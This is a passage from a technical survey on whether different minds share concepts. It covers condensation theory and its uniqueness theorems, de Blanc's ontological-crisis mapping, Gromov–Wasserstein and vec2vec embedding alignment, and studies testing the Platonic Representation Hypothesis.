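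A *perfect condensation* has $\chi(Q)=H(X_Q)$ for every set of questions. For example, suppose a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and three more fair coins each choose a word, which is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The data set contains four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The scores for different ways of filing the information are as follows.

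| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint entropy | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If the topic is filed under only words 2 and 3, word 1 needs its own copy, and both copies count toward the score for any question that combines word 1 with another word. A perfect score requires finding the topic and attaching it to exactly the right words.

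### When perfect condensation is possible

Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a perfect condensation:

- **Recovery:** every given variable determines every latent that contributes to it, so $H(Y_S\mid X_i)=0$ whenever $i$ is in $S$.
- **Independence:** once we know the latents above a latent, the only other latents that can add information about it are those below it. In symbols, $P(Y)=\prod_S P(Y_S\mid Y_{\supsetneq S})$.

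We can see where these come from by splitting up the amount by which a score exceeds its minimum. Write $Y_{[Q]}$ for the latents that the clerk fetches in response to $Q$. Then

$$\chi(Q)-H(X_Q)=D_{KL}\Big(P(Y_{[Q]})\,\Big\|\prod_{S\cap Q\neq\varnothing}P(Y_S\mid Y_{\supsetneq S})\Big)+H(Y_{[Q]}\mid X_Q).$$

The Kullback–Leibler term measures how much the fetched latents depend on each other in ways the latents above them don't explain. The other term measures the information the clerk fetched that the answers don't reveal. Neither can be negative, so a perfect score requires both to be zero.

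Some ordinary arrangements make that impossible. For example, a staircase light can have a switch at each end and be on when exactly one switch is up. If the switches are independent fair bits $U$ and $V$, the light is $U\oplus V$ (read "U xor V"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Any two of these three variables are independent, but any two determine the third.

Suppose the given variables are the two switches and the light. Each has one bit of entropy, each pair has two bits, and so do all three together. If a perfect condensation existed, we could work out the size of the latent common to all three by adding the single entropies, subtracting those of the pairs and adding back that of all three:

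$$3\times1-3\times2+2=-1\text{ bit.}$$

Demski's general reason why perfect condensation can fail is that *interaction information*, the quantity just calculated, can be negative, while no latent can contain a negative number of bits. Repeating the calculation with some allowance for error shows that at least one set of questions must still take a quarter of a bit too much, so the failure is more than a tiny error. The choice of what to store determines which questions take extra bits. Storing each variable separately means that the question about all three takes three bits instead of two. Storing only the switches, and tagging both with the light, means that the question about the light alone takes two bits instead of one.

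### What two perfect condensations have in common

Suppose Alice has a perfect condensation $Y$ and Bob has another, $Z$, of the same given variables. Write $Y_{\supseteq S}$ for the latent $Y_S$ together with all the latents above it. By Theorem 5.15, for every set $S$,

$$H(Y_{\supseteq S}\mid Z_{\supseteq S})=H(Z_{\supseteq S}\mid Y_{\supseteq S})=0.$$

The argument is closely related to the one for natural latents. Suppose $S$ contains $X_1$ and $X_2$. By recovery, Alice's group $Y_{\supseteq S}$ is a function of $X_1$, so it is a function of the latents Bob uses for $X_1$. Likewise, it is a function of the latents he uses for $X_2$. By independence, those two collections share no information beyond the latents that appear in both, so Alice's group is a function of the latents Bob uses for both $X_1$ and $X_2$. If $S$ has more members, repeating the argument leaves only Bob's latents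 that contribute to all of $S$. Swapping Alice and Bob gives the other direction.

A made-up example, not taken from the published work on condensation, shows how much freedom this leaves. Let $A$ be whether it rained, $B$ whether it was windy, and $N_1,N_2,N_3$ the local readings at three weather stations. All five are independent fair bits. The stations report

$$X_1=(A,B,N_1),\qquad X_2=(A,B,N_2),\qquad X_3=(A,N_3).$$

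Alice uses $A$ for all three reports, $B$ for the reports from stations 1 and 2, and each $N$ for its own station's report. Bob does the same but replaces $B$ with $A\oplus B$, which is 1 when there was rain or wind but not both. He can still reconstruct every report because he can recover $B$ from $A$ and $A\oplus B$.

Both condensations are perfect. In each, answering a question about station 1 requires three bits, station 3 requires two, any two stations require four, and all three require five. These numbers equal the joint entropies. Alice does no better on the simple score either, because Bob's five latents are also independent fair bits.

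As the theorem guarantees, $(A,B)$ and $(A,A\oplus B)$ determine each other. Yet $B$ and $A\oplus B$ have no mutual information: knowing only that there was rain or wind, but not both, still leaves even odds on wind. Alice therefore can't learn whether it was windy from any single latent of Bob's. The latent he files under the same stations as her wind latent helps only when combined with the one above it. The correspondence is therefore between latents taken together with everything above them.

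The ambiguity disappears if the list of questions also includes a station that reports wind but not rain, $X_4=(B,N_4)$. Bob can't attach $A\oplus B$ to this report, because nobody could recover it from the report alone. Every perfect condensation now has a latent equivalent to $B$, attached to stations 1, 2 and 4, with only a constant latent above it. Whether the theory picks out the concept of wind therefore depends on which questions both agents have to answer.

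Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and hopes to explain what different minds have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski observes that the mathematics nevertheless gives conditions for a correct set of latents, up to isomorphism. The weather station example shows that this isomorphism doesn't have to pair concepts one to one, and that it depends on which variables are given, which the theory doesn't specify.

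### Natural latents as a special case

Any exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation. The construction attaches the natural latent to every given variable, attaches a copy of each given variable to itself, and leaves the other latents empty. If two agents each use this construction, nothing is above their top latents, so by Theorem 5.15 those latents determine each other, which is the earlier result about two natural latents. If the natural latents are only approximate, their mediation and redundancy errors carry over into the score.

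In a perfect condensation, all the latents that contribute to at least two of a chosen set of given variables together mediate between those variables. These latents can be recovered from the chosen variables after leaving out any one of them, but a single variable may not be enough. For the first three weather stations, the latents are $(A,B)$. Any two of the stations' reports are enough to recover both latents, but station 3's report alone isn't.

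The collection is a natural latent in the full sense if nearly all the information that the chosen variables share is common to every one of them. Otherwise, some of it is shared by only a subset, such as the wind that only some stations report. Condensation is more general because it keeps track of which variables share what, but it loses the guarantee that each separate latent has an equivalent.

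### Imperfect condensations

Real data seldom allow an exact condensation. Consider 36 points scattered on a sheet of paper in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, with the centres in each group fairly close together, and all four have roughly the same shape. Here are some ways to model the same distribution of points:

- Generate the points one after another, with each depending on all the earlier ones. A question about all 36 costs exactly their joint entropy, but a question about the last point requires the random choices behind every earlier point.
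- Feed one long random vector into a neural network that produces the whole picture. Every question then requires the whole vector.
- Use separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres, the common shape and the position of each point. A question about one point requires only that point's latents and the few above them.

The models could make identical predictions, but only the one with separate latents scores well on most questions. Ordinary language models generate each piece of text based on the pieces before it, so the way a model generates data need not resemble a good condensation.

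The model with separate latents still has a small excess score, because one point locates its cluster's centre fairly closely but not exactly. If the independence condition holds, this excess is $H(Y_{[Q]}\mid X_Q)$, the uncertainty that remains about the fetched latents once we know the points $X_Q$.

Theorem 6.8 extends the correspondence to cases like this. In outline, let $W$ be any group of Alice's latents and choose several sets of questions, $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$. Write $Z_{[Q_1,\dots,Q_k]}$ for those of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one given variable in each of $Q_1,\dots,Q_k$. Then

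$$H(W\mid Z_{[Q_1,\dots,Q_m]})\le\sum_{k=1}^{m}H(W\mid X_{Q_k})+\sum_{k=2}^{m}I\big(Z_{[Q_1,\dots,Q_{k-1}]};Z_{[Q_k]}\,\big|\,Z_{[Q_1,\dots,Q_k]}\big).$$

The left side is Alice's remaining uncertainty about her own latents after she sees Bob's selected latents. The conditional entropies on the right measure how poorly each set of answers reveals her latents. The mutual information terms measure how far Bob's latents depart from the independence condition. In the perfect case, we can let $W$ be $Y_{\supseteq S}$ and let each $Q_k$ be a single member of $S$. Every term on the right is then zero, which gives Theorem 5.15 again.

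Larger sets of questions make Alice's latents easier to recover, which tightens the bound. But they also let in more of Bob's latents, so the conclusion locates her concept in his model less precisely. When information has leaked from one of Bob's latents into its neighbours, Alice has to include those neighbours.

### Almost perfect condensation

The general theorem is hard to apply without knowing which sets of questions to choose. Eisenstat has since proposed a simpler set of conditions, *almost perfect condensation*, under which good choices are available. Fix a small error $\epsilon$, a number $r$ and a limit on how many latents there are. The conditions are:

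- The number of non-constant latents stays within the limit.
- If $Q$ includes at least $r$ of the given variables to which $Y_S$ contributes, then $H(Y_{\supseteq S}\mid X_Q)\le\epsilon$.
- Take any two groups of latents, each of which includes everything above its members. Given the latents in both groups, the groups have at most $\epsilon$ bits of mutual information.

The main gain is that no single given variable has to reveal a latent. For example, each given variable could be the sum of one roll each of two different dice from a bag, where every die has its own unknown bias. One sum gives very little information about either die's bias. But if each die contributes to enough sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same sums, every bias can be estimated accurately from all the sums together. The biases can then form an almost perfect condensation.

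How well two such condensations match depends on whether their latents are *well-separated*. Roughly, this means that the sets of given variables to which any two latents contribute differ by more than a few variables. Latents that belong to a single given variable are exempt. If both condensations are well-separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one is still nearly a function of a small number of latents in the other. Eisenstat (2026) presents an approximate uniqueness theorem of this kind in a September talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, as a possible explanation of why different neural networks learn representations that partly correspond to each other and to human concepts.

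A one-to-one pairing doesn't remove the ambiguity about wind. Suppose a thousand stations report rain and wind and another thousand report only rain. The latents are now well-separated, and the pairing matches Alice's $B$ with Bob's $A\oplus B$, because both contribute to the same thousand stations. But these two latents still have no mutual information, and each determines the other only if we also know whether it rained.

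A random walk shows how the pairing can fail. A walker takes one step left or right each second, and two agents, Alice and Bob, summarise the path. Each divides the time into two intervals, divides those again and so on, and records the walker's position at every cut. The independence condition holds exactly for any choice of cuts, because the walker's past and future are independent given its current position. But if Alice and Bob cut at different times, neither has a latent for the walker's position at the other's cuts. Alice can only estimate a position Bob recorded from a few of her own records at nearby times, with an uncertainty that depends on the details of the walk.

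Ordinary scenes may be more like the random walk than the bag of dice. Suppose the given variables are the colours at many points in a picture of a tree, and the latents describe the whole tree and each of its branches. Matching the tree latent by itself requires working out the tree's overall shape from points that all miss a particular branch, which is easy if the branch is a twig but may be impossible if it is large. The points' positions also matter, since a hundred points on one leaf reveal less about the tree than a hundred spread over it. Eisenstat has suggested replacing the simple count $r$ with a condition that accounts for this geometry, but doubts that many visual scenes would satisfy even that condition.

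The new conditions are no longer stated in terms of how much information must be retrieved, but they are still related to it. If the conditioned scores are within $\epsilon$ of their minimum, recovery and independence hold to within $\epsilon$. The converse needs a stronger recovery condition. In the dice example, the clerk must fetch two precise biases to answer a question about one sum, which barely reveals them, so the score is poor even though the condensation may be almost perfect. One way to bring the score closer to the conditions is to subtract the part that arises only because a question involves too few given variables.

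### Condensation without probabilities

Like the theory of natural latents, condensation has an algorithmic version, in which the length of the shortest program replaces entropy. But the most direct translation of Demski's notebooks into this version fails on a simple example.

*Algorithmic* here means that every notebook contains an actual string of bits. One example is a long random string in which 70 per cent of the digits are ones, with each digit treated as a given variable. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* explains that the natural arrangement, with one notebook for the 70 per cent figure and another for each digit, doesn't work because a notebook for a single digit can't be shorter than one bit. A thousand digits have an entropy of about 881 bits, but a thousand separate notebooks need at least 1,000. One can either keep the separate notebooks and drop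 the 70 per cent figure, since it doesn't shorten them, or store digits in batches and have to read too many bits to answer questions about just one or two digits.

A possible fix is to use the top notebook to assign probabilities to the contents of the others, and to measure those contents by their code length under these probabilities. A one would then count as $-\log_2 0.7\approx0.51$ bits and a zero as about 1.74, for an average of 0.88. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* attributes a similar approach to Eisenstat but describes it as possibly unfinished.

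The almost perfect conditions also have an algorithmic form, in which one program takes the latent strings and prints the data. A proof sketch covers only two arrangements of latents, and its error grows each time the step that narrows down Bob's latents has to be repeated. The sketch leaves open whether a full one-to-one matching needs another assumption, such as that every latent is necessary. Without such an assumption, one agent might have extra latents with no counterpart in the other's model.

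### Applying the score to trained networks

Demski suggests two uses for condensation in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers could treat a network's internal activity as the given variables and look for latents that condense it, or design new networks that organise information this way from the start.

An early experiment instead used words as the given variables and took candidate latents from inside a tiny language model trained on the animals-and-tools data. A weighted sum of the model's internal activity recovered the topic perfectly, but this didn't show which words the topic contributes to. Assigning the topic to the words it correlates with gives the correct arrangement, because it correlates with all three. But deleting the topic from the network would worsen the predictions for only words 2 and 3, because the network has to predict word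 1 before it receives any evidence of the topic. Assigning the topic by its effects on prediction therefore produces the inefficient arrangement in the bottom row of the table.

The experiment then compared ways of finding candidate latents in larger settings, including GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The methods included the *sparse autoencoder*, which describes each internal state using a few active features from a large set, and *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control. On artificial data with known yes-or-no latents, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the best possible improvement over storing each observation separately. It also performed best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

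Principal component analysis scored best on a task in which GPT-2 had to recognise a repeated word. The shared information was which of 50 words had appeared, about 5.6 bits, and each method was limited to four yes-or-no features. Each sparse autoencoder feature identified a single word, while the principal component analysis features split the whole list into broad groups, which conveyed more about the word. The score therefore depended partly on whether a method's features suited how the information was structured, even when the network had clearly learned that information.

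On random passages from the web, no method did better than storing each word separately. This may only be because fixed word positions are poor given variables for ordinary prose, where a subject or verb can appear anywhere. The experiment also didn't test Eisenstat's central claim. Testing it would require obtaining two condensations of the same data independently, both with good scores, and checking whether their latents determine each other in the groups that the theorem predicts.

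## Matching two concept systems by their internal relations

Natural latents and condensation both compare Alice's concepts with Bob's through data that both agents predict. Neither theory covers the case where there are no such data, such as when Alice learns from ordinary photographs and Bob learns from infrared images of different places. Alice has to infer how warm an engine is, but Bob's sensor reads it directly, so her latent variable is his observable. A detailed outside model of the world behind both sets of images would connect their concepts, but people communicate concepts to each other without one.

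We can compare how the items within each concept system relate to each other. For example, a cat may be more like a dog than like an aeroplane in both systems. If enough of these relations agree, they may show which item in one system corresponds to which item in the other.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc (2011) made an early proposal of this kind in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It concerns what should happen to a single agent's goal when that agent changes its mind about what the world is made of. As in the diamond example, the programmers may have written the goal in terms of atoms, which a new quantum model may not clearly contain.

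De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. Actions move the model between states, and states produce observations, both with some probability. In the old model, $O_0$, a utility function gives every state a value. To value the states of the new model, $O_1$, he looks for a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. Each new state gets the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities in its distribution.

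The map between the two models' states should depend only on the models' structure, not on the states' names. If the models are nearly isomorphic, the map should be nearly an isomorphism. De Blanc therefore adds a second map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse, and requires that each model can simulate the other. For example, one could predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. This prediction should be close to the new model's own.

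Let $T^x$ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ its table of observation probabilities. The search minimises

$$\sum_x\Big[D_{KL}(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D_{KL}(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D_{KL}(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D_{KL}(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where each term adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the observation terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables, but the text makes the intention clear.)

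In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several solutions. The best one matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle square about evenly between the old corridor's two inner squares. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

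Much of this success comes from the two models sharing the same observations and actions. If the agent couldn't tell left from right, the new corridor would fit the old one just as well backwards. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors are replaced, which is closer to Alice and Bob's situation.

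### Matching two tables of distances

When the two systems share no inputs or outputs, the usual approach starts with a table for each system showing how far apart each pair of items is. For people, the entries can be ratings of how different two things seem. For a neural network, they can come from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the network computes for inputs such as words or pictures. An embedding can be treated as a point in space, so the entry for two items can be the distance or angle between their embeddings.

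Suppose Alice puts cat and dog at a distance of 1, dog and aeroplane at 5, and cat and aeroplane at 6. Bob has three unlabelled items, *p*, *q* and *r*. His distances are 1.2 between *p* and *r*, 5.5 between *p* and *q*, and 6.1 between *q* and *r*. Each way of matching Bob's items to Alice's is scored by the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding distances, so a lower score is better. The best of the six possible matchings makes *r* the cat, *p* the dog and *q* the aeroplane, for a score of 0.30. Swapping the cat and the dog raises the score to 1.50, and any matching that misplaces the aeroplane scores at least 34. The aeroplane is therefore clearly identified, but a little noise could reverse the cat and the dog.

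Write $D$ for Alice's table, $D'$ for Bob's and $\pi$ for a pairing that sends Alice's item $i$ to Bob's item $\pi(i)$. The problem is to find

$$\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2.$$

Matching two concept systems by their internal relations is a *quadratic assignment problem*. It is hard because how well one pair fits depends on how all the other items are paired. The number of possible matchings also grows very quickly, from about 3.6 million for ten items to about $10^{144}$ for 93.

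*Gromov–Wasserstein* alignment makes the search easier by allowing partial assignments. It replaces the pairing with a table $\Gamma$, in which $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the share of item $i$ that goes to item $k$, and minimises

$$GWD=\min_\Gamma\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$

Each term compares the distance between Alice's items $i$ and $j$ with the distance between Bob's items $k$ and $l$, and weights the difference by how much $\Gamma$ matches $i$ to $k$ and $j$ to $l$. $\Gamma$ must assign every item on both sides in full, so none can go unmatched.

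Many programs also add a term that favours spreading the shares out, which makes the search smoother. The search can still stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Researchers therefore run it many times and keep the solution with the lowest distance. They look at the true labels only afterwards, to count the correct matches. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Gromov–Wasserstein alignment in 2018 to match words in different languages without a dictionary.

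### Colours in people and language models

Colours make a good test because people can rate their similarity and the correct matches are known. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used similarity ratings for pairs drawn from 93 colours, given by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. They asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from the hexadecimal colour codes used on web pages. For comparison, they calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces. RGB describes the red, green and blue light from a screen, and LAB is designed to reflect how different two colours look to people.

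They first correlated the tables with the labels known, then hid the labels and ran the alignment 500 times. Guessing would correctly match about one of the 93 colours.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation, labels known | Colours matched, labels hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

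The correlations for GPT-4 and LAB are close, but blind matching succeeds with GPT-4 and fails with LAB. A high correlation can come from broad agreement, such as reds being unlike greens, without enough detail to tell one red from another. The count of correct matches also doesn't capture some partial success. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly between similar colours, while the LAB alignment put colours in quite different places.

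People with red–green colour blindness live in the same world as everyone else and talk with them about its colours, but the method couldn't match the two groups' tables. So a translation may exist even when the method can't work it out from similarities alone.

GPT-4's success is less informative about what is inside the model. It produced its ratings from a prompt that began by mentioning how people described colours, so it may have reproduced human judgements learned from text. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's embeddings and say that it remains unclear whether the model represents colours internally as people do. A version of GPT-4 given patches of colour produced similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate.

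### Pictures and words without captions

One test that does use internal representations compares vision models with language models. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged a vision model's embeddings of all the pictures in each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, from standard sets of labelled pictures. They also averaged a language model's embeddings of several phrases about each class. They then tried to match the picture averages to the phrase averages using only the distances within each set.

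With ten classes, a computer can check every way of pairing them. Most of the vision models tested correctly matched more than the 10 per cent of classes expected by chance. The best was DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without labels or captions. With suitable language models, it matched 80 per cent of the classes in one set of pictures and 100 per cent in another.

These results depended on finding the best possible pairing. In one comparison of search methods, the best pairing matched every class correctly, but a common Gromov–Wasserstein program stopped at a worse one and got only about a third of the classes right. Blind matching may therefore sometimes fail because the search is weak, even when the representations agree well enough to be matched.

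Schnaus and colleagues found accurate matches for many sets of fewer than 40 classes, but they had used the true labels to choose sets whose distances agreed most closely across the two models. This shows that such sets exist, but not that someone could find them without the labels. Adding other classes made the matching worse, and with 100 classes even their improved search method couldn't establish the best solution.

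In a practical version, a program sorted unlabelled pictures into ten clusters and then matched the clusters to words. The best combination of models labelled 51 per cent of the pictures correctly, much better than chance but far worse than an ordinary classifier.

In one of the paper's checks, shuffling more and more of the correct pairing steadily reduced the agreement between the tables of distances, as expected. But this also happened with networks whose weights were random. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the pictures and phrases themselves, so similar distances don't show that training made the two kinds of model alike.

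Both the colour experiment and this one guaranteed that every item had a counterpart. Nobody can guarantee this when searching an unfamiliar ontology for a human concept. Schnaus and colleagues give the example of "freedom of speech", which appears in text but has no obvious picture. The standard method would still assign it a picture. They also note that symmetries can leave several pairings equally good.

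### Translating one space into another

Another approach is to learn a rule that converts any point in one space into a point in the other, rather than matching a fixed list of items. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text. Its method, vec2vec, learns to convert one text model's embeddings into another's without using any text embedded by both models. It draws on earlier work that translated words between languages, including *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* by Conneau and colleagues. However, two languages have many words with the same meaning, whereas vec2vec learns from two collections of entirely different passages.

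The method is *adversarial*, meaning that it trains networks with opposing objectives. A translator network converts embeddings from the first space to the second, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish the results from genuine embeddings in the second space. The translator improves until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them.

That isn't enough to make the translation correct. A translator could give every passage about football the embedding of a passage about cooking, and the other way round, as long as the whole collection still looked genuine. Jha and colleagues therefore add several penalties:

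- An embedding that goes into the shared format used by both models and back to its own space should return unchanged.
- An embedding that goes to the other space and back should also return unchanged. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the translators in the two directions, this penalty is

$$\mathbb E_x\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2+\mathbb E_y\|F_1(F_2(y))-y\|^2.$$

- Translation should keep the pattern of similarities between embeddings.

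The round trips alone wouldn't reveal that the translator had swapped football and cooking, because swapping them twice restores the original. Comparing the pattern of similarities can detect the swap if football and cooking relate differently to other subjects.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model, taken from questions and Wikipedia answers. They translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings was the right one. The nearest embedding was the right one 82 to 100 per cent of the time for pairs of models built on different underlying networks. A Gromov–Wasserstein method almost never found the right embedding for these pairs, even though its task was easier because it had both sets of embeddings to match. Success means less for models built on the same kind of network, since their embeddings could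 often be compared without translation.

The translated embeddings also retained information about the original text. Jha and colleagues ran them through an existing program that reconstructs text from embeddings, and the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80 per cent of a small set of company emails, as judged by another language model. Someone who steals a database of embeddings could therefore learn about the documents behind it without access to the model that made them.

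Training this method often fails, so the reported results are the best of several attempts. In one test, the full method was 91 per cent accurate, but removing any of three main components, or not tuning the training settings, reduced accuracy to zero. The translator was right only 1 per cent of the time with 10,000 passages for the first model instead of a million, but 81 per cent of the time with 50,000. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

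Accuracy also varied with how much the texts and models differed from those used in training. For models built on different networks, it ranged from 53 to 100 per cent on tweets and from 1 to 60 per cent on medical records. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, it ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent. These results fit the limited form of the conjecture that Jha and colleagues propose, which covers networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. That form would not cover Alice's photographs and Bob's infrared images.

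### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Relational matching would work much more widely if capable models all arrived at the same pattern of relations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name compares pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners there can see of the things outside.

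Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the reasoning behind the hypothesis. Two models that learn similar representations from the same data may both just reflect quirks of those data. Agreement between a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text is better evidence that their representations reflect something in the world. Huh tested five vision models and 11 language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found that the agreement rose steadily as the models became more powerful.

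His main measure takes each picture and finds the ten others that are closest to it according to the vision model. It then finds the ten captions closest to that picture's caption according to the language model, and counts how many of the ten the two lists share. If $\mathcal N^a_k(i)$ and $\mathcal N^b_k(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the score for that item is

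$$s_i=\frac{|\mathcal N^a_k(i)\cap\mathcal N^b_k(i)|}{k}.$$

The final score is the average over all items. Because the calculation uses the captions to match pictures with texts, it measures how similar two systems are once the correct pairing is known. Blind matching also needs the correct pairing to fit better than all the others, so it could fail to find a translation even if the convergence is real.

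### Measuring the convergence again

In 2026 a group at EPFL, a Swiss university, questioned whether the similarity scores meant what they seemed to mean. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the group's head, Maria Brbić, says they started by asking why two random models that had never seen any data should score above zero.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. The first is the *width* of the models, meaning how many numbers are in each embedding. Suppose two sets of embeddings are unrelated, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers per item, each standardised to have variance 1. For $n$ items, every number in one set still has a small accidental covariance with every number in the other. The squares of these covariances add up, on average, to

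$$\frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}.$$

Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), are affected by this accidental similarity, so wider models look more alike. Counting shared neighbours is much less affected, because two unrelated models share on average only $k/(n-1)$ of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in a set of $n$ items, however wide the models are.

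The other reason is *depth*, the number of layers. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 30-layer models give 900 chances for a high score, while two 10-layer models give 100. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, which could make scores rise with capability even if the representations were no more alike.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions, redoing the entire calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They count a real score only if it is higher than about 95 per cent of the shuffled scores. They then rescale the part above that threshold so that 0 means no detectable relationship and 1 still means perfect similarity.

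They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures, as Huh had. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. For the measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of the vision models in which items are close together, but not in the actual distances, even between close neighbours.

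Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge only on which items are near each other. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, not a refutation. The weaker hypothesis is still a substantial loss for blind matching, because the Gromov–Wasserstein objective relies on distances agreeing.

### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

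Even the agreement about neighbours may be less detailed than it appears. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent. The set may contain only a few vehicles besides a given car, so two models can agree on that car's neighbours simply because no other pictures resemble it more.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures to choose from. DINOv2 and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures, but 0.8 per cent among 15 million. In a larger set, the vision model can match a car to one in the same pose while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car, so both matches can be reasonable even though the pictures differ.

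Some decline is unsurprising because finding the same ten neighbours among millions of items is a much stricter test, and 0.8 per cent is still far above chance. But when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the sets in the same way for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, each pair still shared between 35 and 62 per cent of its neighbours. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady as the sets grew when they counted the closest 1 per cent of items instead of the closest ten, which suggests that the two kinds of model have similar broad categories but differ in the details.

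Poor captions don't fully explain the disagreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues paired a well-known collection of labelled photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped improving at around 100 to 250 words. On a measure dominated by the main directions of variation, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of that between good vision models. On a measure that ranks the distances between all the pictures, it was only 51 to 58 per cent. Agreement was highest when only the three most important directions in each space were compared, and fell as more were added.

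They also checked whether newer language models continue the rise that Huh had found. They don't on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Models that beat the strongest one in the original experiment agree with DINOv2 to about the same degree, and extending the old trend predicts their agreement less accurately than using their average. The trend partly continues on tests of predicting text. These comparisons kept the vision models fixed, so they don't show what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

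Koepke and colleagues attribute the successes of blind matching to restricted conditions, such as Schnaus and colleagues' use of at most 100 classes. The criticism applies less to vec2vec's translations between text models, because models that use the same kind of data kept much of their detailed agreement. It does suggest that matching a vision model to a language model can pick out the aeroplane in the earlier example but may mix up the cat and the dog. The owner of the diamond in the vault needs a similarly fine distinction, between the diamond and a good fake.

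In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies seem to conflict partly because they use different standards of agreement. They arrange the standards in a *lattice*, which ranks some as stronger than others. The convergence in the Platonic hypothesis belongs at the top, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, a standard near the bottom. Isola told Quanta Magazine that he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not, because scientists look for what is universal.

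### Shared world or shared data?

Even where models agree, this may be because they have similar designs and learn from similar human-made material, rather than because they have found categories in the world that every capable mind would use. Current language and vision models learn from text, photographs and code that people made. The photographs mostly show things of a size people can see, from angles people chose. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but these also come from instruments that people built to record what interested them.

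This explanation could account for several of the experimental results. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. Kawakita and colleagues note that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 presumably learned mostly from English, which may have helped their colour ratings match. Alexei Efros, who worked with Koepke on the paper and formerly advised three of the four people who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design.

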